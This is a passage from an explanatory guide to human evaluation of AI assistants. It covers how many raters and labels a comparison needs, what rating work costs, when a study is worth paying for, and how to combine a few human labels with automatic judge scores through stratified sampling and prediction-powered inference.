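When the metric was accuracy, one or two labels per text were best on four of the five datasets. The fifth had 12 possible labels, so a single label was weak evidence of which was most common. When the metric was total variation, the best designs used at least 40 labels per text, and 1,000 labels in total were always enough. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude from these results that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten.

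That advice does not apply to an average preference, and the most extreme designs in the table would be risky in practice. A thousand labels at 120 per comment cover only about eight comments, and 250 labels at 240 per tweet cover one tweet. These designs worked in the simulation because B had the same share of noise on every text. A real system may handle most requests well and fail on one kind, which a sample of eight could easily miss. The researchers have not tested their designs by collecting new labels.

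### When disagreement is the finding

A team that needs to know how much people disagree needs more than one rater per request. Suppose raters choose B half the time. They may barely notice a difference, or half of them may strongly like B's blunt tone while the other half find it rude. With one rater per request, the totals look the same in both cases, but the team might leave the tone alone in the first and let users choose it in the second.

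Three raters are too few to measure how divided opinion is on a single request. If opinion is evenly split, the share they report will typically be off by 29 percentage points. With 20 raters, the typical error is 11 points. The team could assign 20 raters to each of 50 sensitive requests and one rater to each of the rest. It should not settle disagreements on the sensitive requests by majority vote, because that would hide the split it is trying to measure.

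### The same raters on many outputs

Both the 783-pair calculation and the simulations in *Forest vs Tree* treat every judgement as if it came from a different person. In practice, each rater judges many outputs with the same tastes. If raters' personal rates of choosing B typically differ from the average by 5 percentage points (an invented figure), the result from a panel of three will typically be off by about 2.9 points, and from a panel of 30 by about 0.9, however many requests the panel judges.

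In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of ignoring which items were rated by the same people. In the toxicity dataset, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. Telling two systems apart by accuracy seemed to take 500 labels when the researchers ignored the batches, but took 2,500 when they kept each batch and its raters together. For some other measures, the number only doubled.

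The team should therefore divide the work among many raters and record who judged what. Card and colleagues recommend analysing the results with a mixed-effects model, which estimates the variation between outputs and between raters separately. If the team treats all its judgements as independent, the result will look more certain than it is.

### Why both systems should answer the same requests

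A pairwise comparison always uses the same request for both systems, but a team that scores outputs separately might give each system different requests. This wastes labels, because some requests are harder than others. Suppose system A scores 90, 60 and 30 on three requests and system B scores 92, 63 and 31. Each system's scores range over about 60 points, but B's lead is always between 1 and 3. If the systems had answered different requests, the differences in difficulty would have hidden that lead.

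For N requests per system, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

(V₁ + V₂ − 2C) / N

where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two systems' scores and C is their covariance, which is positive when both tend to do well or badly on the same requests. With different requests, the 2C disappears and the variance is larger.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, used human scores from six WMT datasets to measure how much precision is lost when two systems are rated on different inputs instead of the same ones. The variance rose by 16% to 181% on average, depending on the dataset, and rose for at least 98% of the system pairs in each. The number of labels needed rises in proportion to the variance, so at the upper end a team would need 2.8 times as many for the same precision.

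The three largest increases came from datasets with MQM scores, and the two smallest from datasets where raters gave only an overall score. If overall scores are noisier, they may hide the difficulty that two systems' inputs share, leaving less to gain from matching the inputs. But the datasets also differ in language and year, so the scoring method may not be the cause.

User trials get some of the same benefit when the group using A and the group using B work through the same tasks.

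### What to report

The team should report its result with a confidence interval, which shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Suppose raters choose B in 431 pairs and A in 352, and see no real difference in another 196. B wins 55% of the pairs in which raters made a choice, with a 95% interval from 51.6% to 58.5%. People therefore seem to prefer B, but perhaps only slightly. This interval treats the judgements as independent, so it should be wider if a few raters made most of them.

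An interval also helps prevent the common mistake of reading a non-significant result from a small study as evidence that two versions are equally good. If B wins 52 of 100 pairs, the difference is not significant, but the interval runs from 42% to 62%, so the versions may be equally good or one may be clearly better. Lee recommends calling such a comparison underpowered instead.

When raters score outputs separately, the confidence interval should be for the difference between the two systems' scores. Readers often check whether the systems' separate error bars overlap, but those bars don't reflect the precision gained by giving both systems the same requests. Arawjo's statistics software reports intervals on differences and gives no statistics for fewer than 15 outputs.

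*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022) points out that two systems may differ on very few outputs, so the analysis has to account for ties. If raters see no difference between systems A and B in 80% of pairs and prefer B in 55% of the rest, they prefer B in 11% of all pairs and A in 9%. Reporting only that B won 55% would make a rarely noticeable difference sound much more important.

The report should also give the number of different requests, the number of raters, how many judgements each request received and how many each rater made. "783 judgements" could mean 783 requests with one rater each or 261 requests with three. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to extract such details from 1,603 papers and found that papers often state how much material people labeled but leave out how well the raters agreed, especially in studies that evaluate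 models. Without the agreement figure, someone planning a similar study can't tell whether to pay for more requests or more raters.

Finally, the team should say how it chose the sample size and whether it kept to that size. If it checks the results every day and stops as soon as they become significant, it will find a difference that doesn't exist more than 5% of the time.

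## What human evaluation costs and when it is worth paying for

Raters' pay is the most visible cost of a human evaluation, but it can be less than half of the total. The team also pays platform fees, and it pays for training the raters, labels it later discards and its own staff's time. It may also lose money while it waits for the result.

### The parts of the bill

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost breakdown for one small project. Six crowdworkers on Prolific earned £9 (about $12) an hour for deciding whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants.

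| Part | Cost for six raters |
|---|---|
| Qualification test (20 minutes) | £18 |
| Pilot (1 hour) | £54 |
| Main round (3 hours) | £162 |
| Platform fee | £78 |
| Total | £312 (about $416) |

The fee was an additional cost equal to a third of the raters' pay. Almost a third of that pay was for the test and pilot, although the researchers could still use the labels from both.

The raters labeled 5,000 comments at a cost of 8.3 cents per comment. Some comments had more than one rater, so the raters made 8,150 judgements, at about 5 cents each. The judgements were this cheap because the comments were short. In the main round, a rater labeled about 1,100 comments in three paid hours, or one every ten seconds. At the same hourly pay, a five-minute judgement would cost about $1.33 with the fee.

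The $416 doesn't include the work of designing the task. In an early pilot, raters answered one overall question about each comment and agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the question in two, asking whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it is hostile. Staff have to do this kind of work before the main round, and its cost hardly depends on how many outputs people rate.

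For any project, the basic cost of the ratings is

outputs × labels per output × minutes per label / 60 × pay per hour

If the team expects to discard some labels, it should divide this cost by the share it expects to keep. Discarding 20% raises the cost by 25%, because the replacements need checking too.

### Human labels and GPT-5.2 labels

Hakimi and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 label the comments, using the same two questions. It labeled 25,974 comments for $28 at late-2025 prices, or about 0.1 cents each. To find out which labels were more useful, they trained four small language models to detect hostile comments, using either human or GPT-5.2 labels. The table gives each model's macro F1 (higher is better) on human-labeled comments.

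| Model trained | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, models trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on human labels, or better. With the larger set, GPT-5.2's labels gave better results for three of the four models at less than a tenth of the cost. However, models trained on GPT-5.2's labels made 11% to 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for models trained on human labels. A moderation team that asks people to review only the uncertain cases would therefore miss more of the errors.

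This is good evidence for buying LLM labels to train a classifier, but weaker evidence for using them to evaluate one. Hakimi and colleagues still used human labels for the test set, which took more than half of the human judgements. Without those human labels, they could not have known that the cheap ones worked. They also had an expert relabel 120 of the test comments, and the expert agreed with the crowdworkers' majority on 88%.

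### Advertised pay in late 2026

Evaluating a modern assistant usually takes more skill than labeling short comments, and it pays more. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) collects advertisements from firms that hire people to train and evaluate AI. On December 5, 2026, the median of 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms was $50 an hour, and the typical range was $35 to $150. *AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) gives a median of $60 an hour for coding and software evaluation.

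Rates for the same field vary greatly between platforms. The table shows the lowest and highest median rates among platforms in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covers advertisements from November 7 to December 4, 2026.

| Field | Lowest advertised median per hour | Highest advertised median per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) |
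| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) |

Part of the pay gap arises because the platforms hire in different countries, but a gap remains even within one country. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour and Volga Partners a median of $24. The jobs probably also require different levels of seniority.

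Individual listings give a better idea of what each kind of work pays. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* listing offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. On AITraining.jobs, Mercor also advertised $80 to $90 for a *Geophysics Expert* to design and review tests of AI models. Another Mercor job on that site, *Bilingual German Generalist Expert*, pays $48 to $52. The same page lists a job at another firm, micro1, that pays $40 to $70 for judging prompts and responses.

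News reports give similar figures and some higher ones. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes rates of $150 an hour or more in the market that Mercor, Surge and similar firms serve. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (October 2026) reports lower maximum rates for other specialists.

These are advertised rates, and actual earnings may be lower. The medians are based on advertisements rather than hours worked, so a well-paid listing with one opening can count as much as a listing that hires hundreds. Many of the jobs involve writing training material as well as judging output. AITraining.jobs may earn a commission when someone signs up through its links, which gives it a reason to make the work look attractive. A company buying an evaluation may pay more than the advertised rate because the firm that supplies the raters needs its own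 margin.

### The $500 oncologist

Papers on the cost of expert labels sometimes cite a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes the figure from *CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same lead author. *CancerGUIDE* gives $500 as the cost of an hour of a US board-certified clinician's time in one project, not as the top of a surveyed range or a typical market rate. The researchers obtained the labels through a contractor, so the oncologists themselves may have received less.

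Thirteen oncologists read the records of 121 lung cancer patients and identified the treatment that national guidelines recommended for each. The records averaged about 55,000 characters, or roughly 9,000 words, and each took 46.5 minutes to label. At $500 an hour, one label costs about $390 and the whole set about $47,000. The researchers reported a total of more than 130 hours of specialist time, which would cost at least $65,000 at the same rate. Labeling every record once accounts for only 94 of those hours, and second labels for 11 records add about nine more. The remaining hours may have gone to training or review.

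Even at this price, two oncologists who labeled the same record chose the same treatment only 64% of the time. That figure comes from 11 records, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

Any claim about savings depends heavily on the hourly rate. *Metric Match* proposes a way to choose which outputs people should label when a team wants to check an LLM judge. In one example, the method needs 25 labels instead of 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, the stated saving is $1,041.67. At $50 an hour, the saving would be $104, which might not justify the time it takes to set up the method.

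### Costs that fall on raters

High hourly rates do not necessarily mean a good or secure income. Mercor's generalist listing is for 10 to 20 hours a week, or $500 to $1,200 a week before tax. Workers are independent contractors, and the company can shorten a project or end it early. In the United States, contractors generally pay for their own health insurance and time off. Bianet describes even highly qualified workers in this market as expendable, and says they include people who have lost jobs and recent graduates who cannot find one.

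Earnings are also very unequal. EconoTimes mentions a radiologist who reportedly earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

Paying a fixed amount per batch can shift the risk of slow work onto raters. Suppose a team offers $25 for a batch that it expects to take half an hour. A careful rater who needs 45 minutes earns about $33 an hour instead of $50, so the people who check facts most thoroughly earn the least per hour. Paying for the time raters spend removes this penalty, but the team then needs a way to notice raters who leave the page open without working. If the team refuses to pay for work that looks wrong, raters may start giving the answer they think most others will give, so a team that wants independent judgements should also pay raters who honestly disagree with the majority.

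Some material also harms the people who read it. Hakimi and colleagues warned their raters in advance about xenophobic and dehumanising comments, let them pause or leave without penalty, and paid them whether or not the work was accepted. They also cite reduced exposure to such material as a reason to use LLM labels. Because they used GPT-5.2 to label the full set, people read 5,000 hostile or political comments instead of almost 26,000.

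Evaluation budgets rarely account for raters' unpaid time, fatigue or distress, but a team can relieve some of these burdens. It can pay raters for training and qualification tests, limit the length of sessions, and budget for breaks and support when the material is disturbing. The evaluation then costs more, but only because the team is covering what raters would otherwise have to bear themselves.

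### A benchmark that people judge by hand

For some work, evaluators have paid people to judge every output. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance jobs, such as animation, architecture and game development. It contains 240 projects, each with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. The professionals spent an average of 28.9 hours on each project, and the average price was $633.

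The results can include videos, 3D models and playable games. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues considered automatic systems unable to assess them. They also tried giving evaluators a detailed list of criteria for each project, but an AI's work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards. They settled on the simpler question of whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

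To answer it, raters read the brief, looked through the professional's work and then examined the AI's files in a web viewer that the researchers built for dozens of file types. Raters had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 on average, partly because they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. They explained each verdict in writing. Two or three people judged each piece of work, and the majority decided. In a separate task, raters compared two AI agents' work on the same project, which took 17.4 minutes on average.

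At these speeds, judging one agent on all 240 projects takes between 91 and 137 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is about $4,600 to $6,800, or $19 to $29 per project. The agents' work cost an average of $2.34 per project to produce, roughly a tenth of the cost of judging it.

Ratings were only part of the effort. The researchers bought 550 past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each, about $22,500 in total, and discarded more than half of them. They trained raters with videos and written guidance, and revised the instructions until raters agreed well enough. Agreement eventually reached 94.4%, but high agreement was likely even by chance because almost all of the AI work failed. Two raters who each passed a random 4% of it would agree 92% of the time.

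The researchers' own checks are more convincing. They reviewed every piece of AI work that raters had passed, and two researchers judged a random sample of 50 projects and found none that raters had wrongly failed.

Checking every success was practical because the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would mean reviewing about 100 successes for one model. Each verdict should also take longer, because raters will less often find a missing file or a broken video in the first few minutes. Mazeika and colleagues predicted that judging time and disagreement would rise as AI work improved. Newer models can probably do some of the easier checks. In the 2025 results, 17.6% of the AI's work contained corrupted files, which a program could have flagged before anyone opened them.

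### Pricing the 783 pairs

The team with two versions of an assistant needs people to compare 783 pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55% preference. If three general raters judge each pair, at five minutes per rating and $50 an hour, the ratings take 783 × 3 × 5 / 60 ≈ 196 hours and cost about $9,800. If one expert judges each pair instead, at 20 minutes per rating and $150 an hour, the ratings take 261 hours and cost about $39,000.

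The hourly rates match the middle and top of the advertised range, and the times are invented. Five minutes is enough to read two 300-word answers and spend a couple of minutes marking errors, but not to check many facts. The next table adds the other costs. These are also invented, except for the platform fee of one third, which is the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid.

| Part | Three general ratings per pair | One expert rating per pair |
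|---|---|---|
| Ratings | $9,800 | $39,150 |
| Replacing 10% of ratings | $1,100 | $4,350 |
| One hour of training each (30 raters or 10 experts) | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Platform fee | $4,100 | $15,000 |
| 60 hours of staff time at $100 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $22,500 | $66,000 |

The general raters' study costs more than twice as much as its ratings alone. The team doesn't need three ratings per pair to find out which version people prefer. With one rating per pair, the total falls to about $12,800 and the study still has an 80% chance of detecting the preference, compared with about 97% for three ratings, assuming that raters agree with a kappa of 0.3. Cutting the ratings by two thirds saves only 43% of the total because training and staff time cost the same either way. Showing several outputs together might reduce the cost further, as it cut raters' time per segment by almost a third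 in one translation study.

A team that evaluates many versions should also consider which costs recur. GDPval, the test of professional work, needed about 2,000 hours of expert comparisons for each model, which would cost about $300,000 at $150 an hour. The maintainers who created FrontierCode spent over 6,000 hours on its tasks. That would cost at least $360,000 at the $60 median that AITraining.jobs gives for coding work, but programs can apply the resulting criteria to every later model. The two benchmarks measure different things, so their prices are not directly comparable. Still, written criteria can be cheaper once a team has more than a few models to test, provided the criteria capture what matters.

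### What a better decision is worth

An evaluation is worth paying for if it prevents enough expensive mistakes. If L is the cost of choosing the wrong version, p₀ the chance of doing so without the study and p₁ the chance with it, the study's value is

L × (p₀ − p₁)

To take invented numbers, suppose a wrong choice costs the team $200,000, and the team would choose the wrong version 25% of the time using an automatic judge alone but 10% of the time with the study. The study is then worth up to $200,000 × 0.15 = $30,000. General raters are worth hiring, whether the team counts only the $9,800 for ratings or the full $22,500. Experts would be worth hiring only if they prevented more mistakes.

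The expert ratings would be worth their $39,000 cost only if they cut the chance of a mistake from 25% to about 5% or less. The full $66,000 would never be worth spending, because even a study that removed every mistake would be worth only $200,000 × 0.25 = $50,000.

Experts compare even less favourably with general raters. General raters reduce the chance of a wrong choice to 10%, which leaves an expected loss of $20,000. Experts' ratings cost $29,000 more, so using experts instead would lose money even if they were never wrong. The comparison changes if general raters cannot recognise the mistakes that matter. On tax questions, they might reduce the chance of a wrong choice only from 25% to 22%. Their study would then be worth $6,000 and would not repay its cost either.

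More ratings of the same kind would not help much. If people prefer one version in 55% of pairs, a study of 783 pairs would put the worse version ahead by chance only about once in 400 times, even with one rating per pair. The remaining 10% must therefore come mostly from other causes, such as errors that raters overlook or test requests that differ from what users ask. Extra money would be better spent on better requests, more knowledgeable raters or a trial with real users.

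The hardest number to estimate is p₀. If the team has made similar choices before, it can count how often people's ratings overturned the judge's choice. Otherwise, it should try several values. With a reduction from 15% to 6%, for example, the study would be worth $18,000, enough to pay for one rating per pair but not three. A study is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. If the company has already promised customers version B on Monday, it should spend the money on finding faults it can still fix.

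### Stakes, reversibility and delay

More expensive evaluation can be justified when mistakes cost more. With the same reduction in the chance of a mistake, from 25% to 10%, the general raters' study breaks even when a mistake costs $150,000. If experts could reduce the chance to 5%, their study would break even at $330,000. For a medical assistant whose failure could cost $2 million, the experts' study would be worth $400,000.

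A company's own losses may also understate the harm from a model's mistakes. If an assistant gives bad medical or financial advice, the user bears much of the harm. A team that counts only lost sales and the cost of withdrawing the product will test too little. It should estimate harm to users separately, and it may decide that some risks are unacceptable however much it would save by testing less.

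Mistakes cost less when the team can reverse them. If it releases version B to 5% of users and can withdraw it within a day, a wrong choice might cost $20,000 instead of $200,000. The study would then be worth only $3,000, and it would make more sense for staff to spend a few hours reading outputs carefully. But the team has to notice a problem before it can reverse the decision. When OpenAI tested the sycophantic ChatGPT update on a small share of users, their ratings looked good, and the company began to withdraw the update only after its full release. A limited release is a poor substitute for human evaluation when users like the fault, fail to notice it or discover it months later.

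Waiting for the results also has a cost, because users go without the better version in the meantime. Thirty general raters could finish 196 hours of work in a few days, and the whole study might take two weeks. Ten experts with five hours a week each would need more than five weeks for the ratings alone. With three ratings per pair, the general raters' study is worth $7,500 more than it costs, so it is no longer worth running if each week of delay costs more than $3,750. With one rating per pair, the limit is about $8,600 a week. The team can reduce the delay by keeping trained raters available and preparing the task before the new version is ready.

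### Cheaper judges

Whether human evaluation is worth paying for also depends on what automatic judging costs. Hakimi and colleagues describe their cost figures as a snapshot of late 2025, because crowdworkers' pay and LLM prices both change.

In one project, a human label cost almost 80 times as much as one from GPT-5.2. If the price of an equally good LLM label fell tenfold (an invented figure) and human pay stayed the same, the ratio would be almost 800 to one. But the LLM bill for labeling all 25,974 comments would fall by only about $25, from $28 to about $3. Many teams will spend the savings on a stronger judge, so their bills may not fall.

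The quality of the judge a team can afford matters more than the saving. Suppose a stronger judge reduces the chance of choosing the wrong version from 25% to 12%. A human study that reduces it to 10% is then worth $4,000 instead of $30,000, and every study priced above costs more than that. The team still needs some human labels to check that the judge has improved this much on the team's own task, and new ones when it starts tuning its models to that judge. Those checks can use far fewer than 783 pairs if the judge's errors are small and similar for both versions.

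Cheaper AI can also increase the demand for human evaluation. When agents can produce a new version of a product every day, the team has more choices to make and cannot spend $22,500 on each. It can use the judge to reject the clearly worse versions and pay people to compare only the few it might release.

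## Combining a few human labels with many automatic scores

A team can have a judge score every output and people label a small random sample, then use both to estimate how people would have rated all the outputs. If done properly, this keeps the judge's bias out of the estimate and requires fewer human labels than using human raters alone.

### Sorting outputs by score before labeling

The simplest method uses the automatic scores only to decide which outputs people label. The team sorts the outputs by score, divides them into groups and has people label a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. The estimate for all the outputs is

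(N₁ȳ₁ + N₂ȳ₂ + … + N_Hȳ_H) / N

where N₁ is the number of outputs in the first group, ȳ₁ is the average human label in that group, H is the number of groups and N is the total number of outputs. In this invented example, people label 200 of 2,000 outputs.

| Judge's score | Outputs | Human labels | Share that people passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 40 | 30% |
| Middle | 600 | 60 | 65% |
| High | 1,000 | 100 | 93% |

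The estimate is (400 × 0.30 + 600 × 0.65 + 1,000 × 0.93) / 2,000 = 72%. An ordinary random sample of 200 might by chance include 110 high-scoring outputs and make the system look too good. This sample always includes 100, so only differences within each group cause random error. The estimate from these 200 labels is therefore as precise as one from about 282 labels in an ordinary random sample.

The judge's bias does not affect the result, because the averages contain only human labels. If the judge overrated every output by the same amount, each group would still contain the same outputs. If its scores were unrelated to quality, the groups would not differ in average quality, and the team would gain nothing from the grouping but lose very little.

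Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the method on datasets that people had already fully labeled. They made each estimate using a quarter of the labels and compared it with the result from the full set. They measured mean squared error, the average squared difference between the two. On three sets of human preferences, the error was 7% to 62% higher without score groups than with ten groups. For more than half of 19 question-answering systems, it was over twice as high. The advantage disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

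Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten groups, or fewer if labels are few. They had 100 labels for one dataset that was already divided into four task categories. Splitting each category into ten groups left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each, and five groups per category worked better.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the scores after people have labeled the sample. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, introduced the idea to language evaluation. They borrowed it from computer simulation, where statisticians call it the method of control variates. In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues developed it into a general method, with confidence intervals and tests, and gave it its present name. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered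 Inference*, give a formula that is equivalent to

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(F − f̄)

Here θ̂ is the estimated average human label over all outputs, and Ȳ is the average human label in the sample. The judge's average score is f̄ on that same sample and F on the unlabeled outputs. The weight λ sets how strongly the judge's scores adjust the human average.

The difference F − f̄ shows whether the sample was easier or harder than the rest. If the judge passed a larger share of the sample than of the other outputs, the sample was probably slightly better than the rest, and the formula lowers the human average. A judge that passes too many outputs does so equally on both sets, so the error cancels out. The correction works only if the team chose the sample at random.

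The original version of PPI sets λ to 1, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. A later version, PPI++, uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise:

λ = ρ × (s_Y / s_f) / (1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's scores, s_Y and s_f are their standard deviations, n is the number of labeled outputs and N is now the number of unlabeled ones.

Suppose a judge scores 2,000 outputs from version B of the assistant as pass or fail, and people label a random 200 of them. All the numbers are invented.

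| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 138 | 6 | 144 |
| People fail | 24 | 32 | 56 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

People pass 72% of the sample and the judge passes 81%, and their verdicts have a correlation of about 0.6. The judge passes 80% of the other 1,800 outputs. A pass-or-fail label with pass rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which on the sample is 0.449 for people and 0.392 for the judge.

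λ = 0.6 × (0.449 / 0.392) / (1 + 200/1,800) ≈ 0.62

θ̂ = 0.72 + 0.62 × (0.80 − 0.81) ≈ 0.714

The estimate of 71.4% is close to the 72% from human labels alone because the sample was fairly typical. The main benefit is a narrower 95% confidence interval, which shrinks from ±6.2 points to ±5.1. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 296 of them. The judge alone would have given an incorrect estimate of 80%, with a margin of only ±1.8 points.

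The team could get the same estimate by grouping the outputs by the judge's verdict. People passed 85.2% of the sampled outputs that the judge passed and 15.8% of those it failed. The judge passed 80.1% of all 2,000 outputs, so the weighted average is 0.801 × 0.852 + 0.199 × 0.158 = 71.4%.

Sorting and PPI draw on much of the same information, so a team that has done one gains little from the other. After sorting outputs into ten groups by score, Liu and colleagues found that the best fixed correction within each group would reduce the error by only a further 1.00% to 5.27%. They calculated that correction from the full set of human labels, which a real team would not have. When they estimated it from the sample instead, much of the gain usually disappeared. Without score groups, a similar correction reduced the error on the preference data by 5% to 38%.

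Sorting is easier to explain and has fewer steps that can go wrong, so it is the better choice if the team has the automatic scores before labeling starts. PPI is useful when people have already labeled an ordinary random sample.

### Why the saving is roughly the squared correlation

Each human label has a part that the judge's score predicts and a remainder that it does not. If the correlation between scores and labels is 0.6, the predictable part accounts for 0.6² = 36% of the variance in the labels. The team has the judge's score for every output, so it knows the average of this part almost exactly, and only the remainder depends on which outputs people labeled. The variance of the estimate therefore falls by about 36%, and the team can reach the same precision with about 36% fewer labels.

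The saving is slightly smaller when the number of unlabeled outputs is limited:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)) = 200 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.9) ≈ 296

With plenty of unlabeled outputs, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between the automatic scores and the human labels, so a mediocre judge saves little. A correlation of 0.3 saves 9% of the labels, 0.5 saves 25% and 0.8 saves 64%. Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7% to 13% with ROUGE and similar metrics on summaries and answers to questions. They also proved that no other unbiased method could guarantee a better result from the same metric. Current judges save more because their scores correlate better with human labels, but the same formula limits their savings.

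Inconsistent raters also limit the saving. The judge cannot predict a rater's random errors, so even a judge that predicted the average opinion on every output exactly would not correlate perfectly with individual labels. The largest possible saving equals the correlation between two raters who label the same outputs.

This limit is severe for the team comparing versions A and B. With raters who agree at a kappa of 0.3, even a perfect judge could reduce the number of pairs the team needs by only 30%, from 783 to about 548. A judge whose scores correlate with the average opinion at 0.8 (an invented figure) would reduce the number by 0.8² × 0.3 = 19%, to about 633. At the prices in the previous section, that would save about $900 of the $12,800 for a study with one general rating per pair. It would save about $11,000 of the $66,000 for the experts' study, if experts were equally inconsistent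 and the judge predicted their opinions equally well.

A task on which raters vary less can raise the limit. Chaganty and colleagues first had crowdworkers rate summaries on a three-point scale. The random variation between raters was as large as the real variation between summaries, which capped the saving at 50%. The researchers then had crowdworkers edit each summary until it read well, and measured how much the text had changed. The random variation fell to 36% of the real variation, and the cap rose to about 74%. But editing cost about $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15, and the amount of editing may not measure exactly the same quality as a rating.

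### A judge no more accurate than the model

Developers of the newest models often have no judge better than the model they want to evaluate. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

To see why, suppose each of the model's answers is either right or wrong, and the judge is no more accurate than the model. A judge that passed every answer would be exactly as accurate as the model. Compared with that, a judge gains one correct verdict for each wrong answer it rejects and loses one for each right answer it rejects. A judge that is no more accurate than the model must therefore reject at least as many right answers as wrong ones.

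In an invented example, 80 of 100 answers are right and a judge gives 80 correct verdicts. In the best case, the judge passes 60 right answers and rejects the other 20 right ones along with all 20 wrong ones. The 60 passed answers are all right, so they add no variance, while the 40 rejected answers are half right and half wrong, which gives that group the highest possible variance. The verdicts therefore reduce the variance by 37.5%, from 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.10.

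The same reasoning works for other numbers if most of the answers the judge passes are right. When the share v of right answers in a group is at least one half, the variance v(1 − v) is at least half the share of wrong answers. Averaged over the passed and rejected groups, the remaining variance is at least half the model's overall error rate. The original variance was no larger than that error rate, so the judge can remove at most half of it, and comes close to that only when the model is almost always right.

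Dorner and colleagues saved even less in their experiments than the theoretical limit allows. The limit does not apply if the judge has an advantage over the model, such as an expert's reference answer. In the 200-label example, the judge agrees with people on 170 outputs (85%), while only 72% of version B's outputs pass. The judge is therefore more accurate than the system it evaluates, so the saving could in principle exceed half, but with a correlation of 0.6 it is well below half.

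### Labeling some groups more than others

A team could save more labels by concentrating them where people's verdicts vary most. If every output in the lowest-scoring group is bad, a few labels there are enough. But the team has to guess where verdicts will vary before labeling starts.

Liu and colleagues estimated the variation in each group from the automatic scores. Where the scores were close to 0 or 1, they assumed people would agree and assigned fewer labels. This reduced the error for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, but the change ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. The 72% increase was for a system whose top group had scores of almost 1, although people approved only 77% of those answers. The rule had cut that group's labels from 25 to five.

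A team can instead measure the variation in a first round of labeling and use it to plan the second. Liu and colleagues tried several such adaptive methods. The best one averaged this plan with the score-based plan, and it had a lower error than the score-based plan alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88.1% to 93.5% of the time, depending on the system. That range fell to 75% to 91% when the plan for the second round used only the first round's results.

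The problem arises because early labels influence their own weight in the average. Suppose the first few labels in a group all happen to be "pass". The group then appears to vary little, so the method collects few further labels there, and the early ones make up much of the group's average. Because they understate the group's variability, they also narrow the interval.

A smaller error in each system's score does not guarantee a better choice between systems. With 100 labels per system, the score-based plan picked the wrong winner 14.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% for proportional sampling. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling and the average of the human labels. Any more complicated method should first be shown to work on earlier data with full human labels.

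Public leaderboards have a stronger reason to collect votes adaptively, because they compare many models and votes on close contests are the most informative. Their rankings are often very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a range of plausible ranks from 1 to 29. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapt PPI to adaptively collected votes by giving more weight to votes on pairs of models that the site was less likely to choose. In simulations, their method cut the cost of evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that the site must keep choosing some comparisons at random unless the judge is perfect.

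### Ranking metrics by the labels they save

When a team compares two systems on the same inputs, the automatic metric has to predict which system's answer people will prefer on each input, and by how much. The relevant correlation is therefore between the difference in the two systems' metric scores and the difference in their human scores. A metric may correlate well with human scores because both are lower on harder inputs, but this does not help the comparison, since the difficulty of an input cancels out when one system's score is subtracted from the other's.

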